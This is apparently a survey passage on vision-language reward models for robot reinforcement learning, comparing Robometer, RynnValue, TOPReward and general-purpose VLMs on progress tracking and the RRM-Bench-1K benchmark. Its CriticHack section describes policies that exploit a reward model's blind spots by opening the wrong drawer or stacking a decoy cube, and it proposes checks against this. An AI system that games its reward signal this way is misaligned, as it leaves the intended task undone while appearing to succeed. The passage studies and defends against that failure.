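The trained model outputs a progress score and a probability of success for each frame, and a preference between two videos.

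Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RynnValue*, replaced the fraction t/T with the number of seconds until the task is complete. They marked where each task ended in more than 7,000 hours of video, then took the labels from the timestamps. The shaping potential is minus the predicted number of seconds. One drawback is that a slow robot and a fast one can have different labels in the same state.

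A model trained on timestamps can easily learn to count frames. To prevent this, Huang, Zhang and colleagues sampled frames at irregular intervals, shuffled many of the sequences, and blocked the model from using its prediction for one frame to make the next. They tested the model on frames in their normal order.

### A clock gets a perfect score

The usual test of a progress score is value-order correlation (VOC), which Ma, Hejna and colleagues introduced. It measures how well the order of the scores matches the order of the frames in a video of a successful attempt. A value of 1 means the scores rise throughout, and −1 means they fall throughout. Some later papers correlate the scores themselves with time, instead of their ranks.

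Any score that rises with time does well on this test. Liang, Lin and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the video and output only the elapsed time. Its VOC was 1.000, higher than any real model's.

A better test compares several attempts at the same task. Kendall's τₐ is the share of pairs of attempts that the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. If there are no ties, a τₐ of 0.64 means that the model ranks 82% of the pairs correctly. The elapsed-time control has a τₐ of 0 because it gives every finished video the same final score.

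Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues removed parts of Robometer's training and measured both quantities on robots and scenes that were new to the model.

| Robometer's training | VOC | Kendall's τₐ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

VOC hardly changed, while the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones doubled. On the same test videos, RynnValue reached an average τₐ of 0.704 across the six datasets, compared with 0.655 for Robometer. RynnValue's τₐ fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames. Under those conditions, the model apparently learned mostly to track elapsed time.

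### Following the text or the clock

Chen, Harrison and colleagues tested whether TOPReward depends on the instruction. They scored 150 videos of successful attempts, first with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. A reward based only on elapsed time would have been the same in both cases. TOPReward's mean was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with the wrong ones, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%.

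They also scored 20 videos against 20 instructions and measured the share of the total score, after rescaling, that fell on the correct pairs. The share was 0.42 for TOPReward and 0.15 for Robometer, with 0.05 expected by chance. Robometer came first in a similar test by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, and RynnValue came first in one by Huang, Zhang and colleagues. These tests show that all three models respond to the text, but they don't establish which follows it best, because each team used its own videos or its own way of calculating the result.

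However, the wrong instructions in these tests described different tasks. A model can reject "fold the towel" for a video of a toy car just because the video shows no towel. None of the tests kept the same objects and reversed the order of two steps. Huang and colleagues had done this with earlier reward models by swapping the halves of a trajectory.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video–Language Models About Time?* (Sadhu and Cooper, 2026) provides some evidence on whether further training makes video models more sensitive to order. Sadhu and Cooper trained four open models with reinforcement learning, using answers that a program could check. Two of the models belong to the Qwen3-VL family, on which Robometer and the best versions of TOPReward are based. They then asked the models questions about videos with the frames in order, shuffled, or removed.

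In 38 of 41 evaluations, the confidence interval for the advantage of correctly ordered frames included zero. After training on questions about simulated collisions, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 37.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy without any frames rose more, from 17.1% to 27.6%, so better guessing or formatting may explain much of the improvement. The smaller Qwen model did gain a clear advantage from ordered frames. The main test had only 105 questions, some of which may be answerable from shuffled frames, so the results don't rule out modest gains in understanding order, but they do show that higher accuracy on questions about time is poor evidence of such gains.

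### A benchmark with real setbacks

Liang, Lin and colleagues built RRM-Bench-1K to separate progress on the task from the passage of time. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots using learned policies to attempt 52 tasks, so the failures were not staged. People marked when the robot completed, failed or undid a step. A program turned these marks into a task-state score, which falls when the robot loses progress it had made.

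Four groups of videos each isolate one difficulty:

- In the first, the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- In the second, a skilful movement breaks a constraint, for example by using the wrong destination or skipping a prerequisite.
- In the third, the robot achieves something and then loses it.
- In the fourth, the camera does not show the decisive evidence.

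The researchers tested 27 evaluators, including specialised reward models and general-purpose VLMs, but not ReWiND or SARM. The main test of frame-by-frame scoring used one-second intervals in which the task state changed, and checked whether the score moved in the same direction. About 90% of these changes were rises, so the F1 score for falls is the informative result. F1 combines the share of reported falls that are real (precision) with the share of real falls that the evaluator detects (recall).

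The table gives results for one camera view. Flora-Rewarder and VLAC-Cut are larger specialised models. The last two rows show general-purpose VLMs that received the whole video in order.

| Evaluator | VOC | Kendall's τₐ | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.788 | 0.271 | 0.240 |
| TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.379 | 0.081 | 0.182 |
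| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.522 | 0.390 | 0.236 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The best F1 for falls was 0.366. GPT-6.1 Sol's reports were usually right, with a precision of 74%, but it missed three quarters of the falls. Most specialised models instead reported too many falls. About four in five of the falls Robometer reported were false, and the median specialised model reported a fall on a quarter of the steps where the task was advancing. An agent trained on such a signal would often lose reward for advancing the task.

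TOPReward's results are much weaker here than in its own paper, where the same VLM reached a VOC of 0.942. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues also measured only about 0.4 on their test videos. The videos differ, and Chen, Harrison and colleagues warn that small changes in the prompt format can make the method perform much worse.

The low F1 scores partly reflect how the benchmark defines a fall. Half of the 1,702 falls mark the end of a failed attempt. For these, the labels give temporary credit while the robot is trying and remove it when the attempt fails. A model that never gave this credit would be marked as missing the fall, although withholding the credit would be reasonable.

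Still, across 131 attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, scores from 17 of the 27 evaluators usually correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with task state. This was true of 75% of the attempts for Robometer and 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The differences between the two correlations were small, with medians of at most 0.05.

### Why whole attempts are easier to judge

The same models did far better when they only had to rank finished attempts. For 28 tasks, Liang, Lin and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. GPT-6.1 Sol's top-scored attempt was the most complete in 85% of cases and Flora-Rewarder's in 75%, compared with 44% for a random choice. When they kept the top tenth of all attempts by Robometer's final score, every one was a full success. With RoboReward, 93% were full successes, even though it had the lowest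 F1 for falls, compared with 47% in a random selection.

Ranking videos is easier than tracking progress within them, because the last images often show the result directly. A model can misjudge every intermediate step and still rank attempts correctly if better attempts end with higher scores. RoboReward has only five grades, which are enough to separate a success from a failure but too coarse for most one-second changes. The training labels also favour ranking, because comparisons and outcome labels concern whole videos, while progress labels from demonstrations treat elapsed time as achievement. Larger versions of the same model did little better at tracking.

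Liang, Lin and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a failed attempt from the first two groups at least as high as a typical success. The rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 56% for TOPReward. These groups contained only 34 failed attempts, so the smallest differences mean little.

### Why a wrong placement looks like progress

When a robot drops a cup, the image shows a setback regardless of the instruction. But if the robot puts the cup on the wrong shelf, it grasps, carries and releases the cup just as it would in a successful attempt, so the reward model must compare the cup's final position with the instruction to detect the error.

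In the benchmark, the general-purpose VLMs lowered their scores 10 to 36 percentage points more often after drops and failed releases than they did overall. After placements at a wrong destination, the difference was at most 4 points. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full completion after the robot released a product into the wrong basket. Robometer did better than the VLMs on wrong placements, but no specialised model detected more than half of them.

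Lost achievements were easier to detect. Robometer detected 55% of them, and one version of Robo-Dopamine detected 68%. VLAC-Cut, the specialised model with the best overall F1 for falls, detected 15%. These figures come from 66 falls in only seven attempts.

The results provide less evidence about the order of steps. Liang, Lin and colleagues group violated prerequisites with wrong objects and destinations and do not score them separately. Their list of causes covers all 1,702 falls, and none of the causes is a step done out of order. Under rules that give credit only when a prerequisite is met, such a step would leave the task state unchanged, and the direction test skips unchanged states. A model could therefore reward every out-of-order step without lowering its score on that test.

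Nearly every evaluator had trouble when the evidence was hidden from view. In 22 videos that showed nothing of the task, six of seven VLMs still reported progress on 55 to 99% of the steps when they compared two images at a time, partly because the prompt required them to choose between better and worse. None of the specialised models could report that the view was insufficient either. Adding camera views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falls from 0.348 to 0.514 on a subset of clips with three views.

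### When a policy trains against the score

A benchmark tests a reward model on attempts that some other policy produced. During reinforcement learning, the policy changes to earn a higher score, so a mistake the reward model rarely makes can become common. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured this with a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They trained the same policy with different rewards and used the simulator's records to see which drawer it opened.

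| Reward used in training | Change in task success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer with re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer would have seemed to be working if judged only by the success rate.

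Robometer's overall accuracy was also high, with a random success scoring above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, however, the figure was only 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is, and wrong drawers made up about 17% of failures before training. The figure for the other failures must have been about 91%, since 0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85. Most of those failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise.

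Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for the best policy when training also penalises moving away from the initial policy π₀. With R(τ) as the reward model's score for trajectory τ and β as the strength of the penalty, the best policy produces τ with probability proportional to

π₀(τ) exp(R(τ)/β).

An outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores lower than success. As an example with invented scores, suppose successes score 0.6, wrong drawers 0.5 and other failures 0.1, and their starting shares are 17%, 14% and 69%. With β = 0.5, the new shares are 32%, 21% and 47%, so wrong drawers become 50% more common despite scoring lower than successes.

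Luo, Xu and colleagues also tested this explanation on a second task, in which a robot had to stack a particular cube with a decoy nearby. From the initial policy's attempts alone, they correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. After training with Robometer, the robot stacked the decoy in 69% of attempts in that arrangement, up from 20%, and the problem did not grow in the other two. The drawer result also held on a real robot arm, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% with the policies trained on Robometer, compared with 10.0% for those trained on true completion.

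Robometer's mismatched training pairs came from different tasks, while PixL2R's involved objects in the same scene. Robometer's pairs did not teach it to distinguish two drawers in one cabinet.

The last row of the table shows a fix. Before scoring an attempt, Luo, Xu and colleagues re-rendered its images with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, so opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. The method needs no labels, but it needs a way to re-render the scene. It also can't help with "open the middle drawer, then the upper one", because the instruction names both drawers and opening them in the wrong order moves only named objects.

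### What the models are already good enough for

Sorting recorded attempts is the safest use, because no policy is being trained to raise the score. Using RynnValue to remove poor segments from demonstrations raised an imitation policy's success rate from 35.0% to 42.5%. Chen, Harrison and colleagues used TOPReward to give more weight to the useful parts of demonstrations, and imitation improved on all six of their real-robot tasks, though with only ten trials per task. The best models can also choose among a few candidate actions. When RynnValue selected from actions that a fixed policy proposed, success rose from 67.5% to 80.0%.

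Dense rewards from these models can train real robots on some tasks. Robometer raised one policy's success rate from 20% to 85% in under 45 minutes. RoboReward reached only 55%, partly because it often gave the top score for picking up the wrong object. RynnValue's potential-based reward reached 72.5% on its online tasks, compared with 52.5% for the strongest baseline. CriticHack is a reason to count wrong-object failures as well as successes in such experiments.

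For instructions with several steps, it is safer to track the order outside the video model. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used a VLM to split a task into two stages, and their system moved to the second when Robometer's output indicated that the first was complete. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but stayed at 20% with RoboReward. This design again moves a pointer through a list of steps, but the video model's output determines when the pointer advances, so a false positive still advances it too early.

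Luo, Xu and colleagues use a check that takes little compute and can be run before any training. They collect attempts from the initial policy, sort them by outcome, and compare the average scores. If a failure scores above the outcomes it could replace, training will probably make it more common. This prediction was right in all nine of their studies. The check should also work for steps done in the wrong order, provided that the initial policy sometimes makes that mistake and someone labels it.
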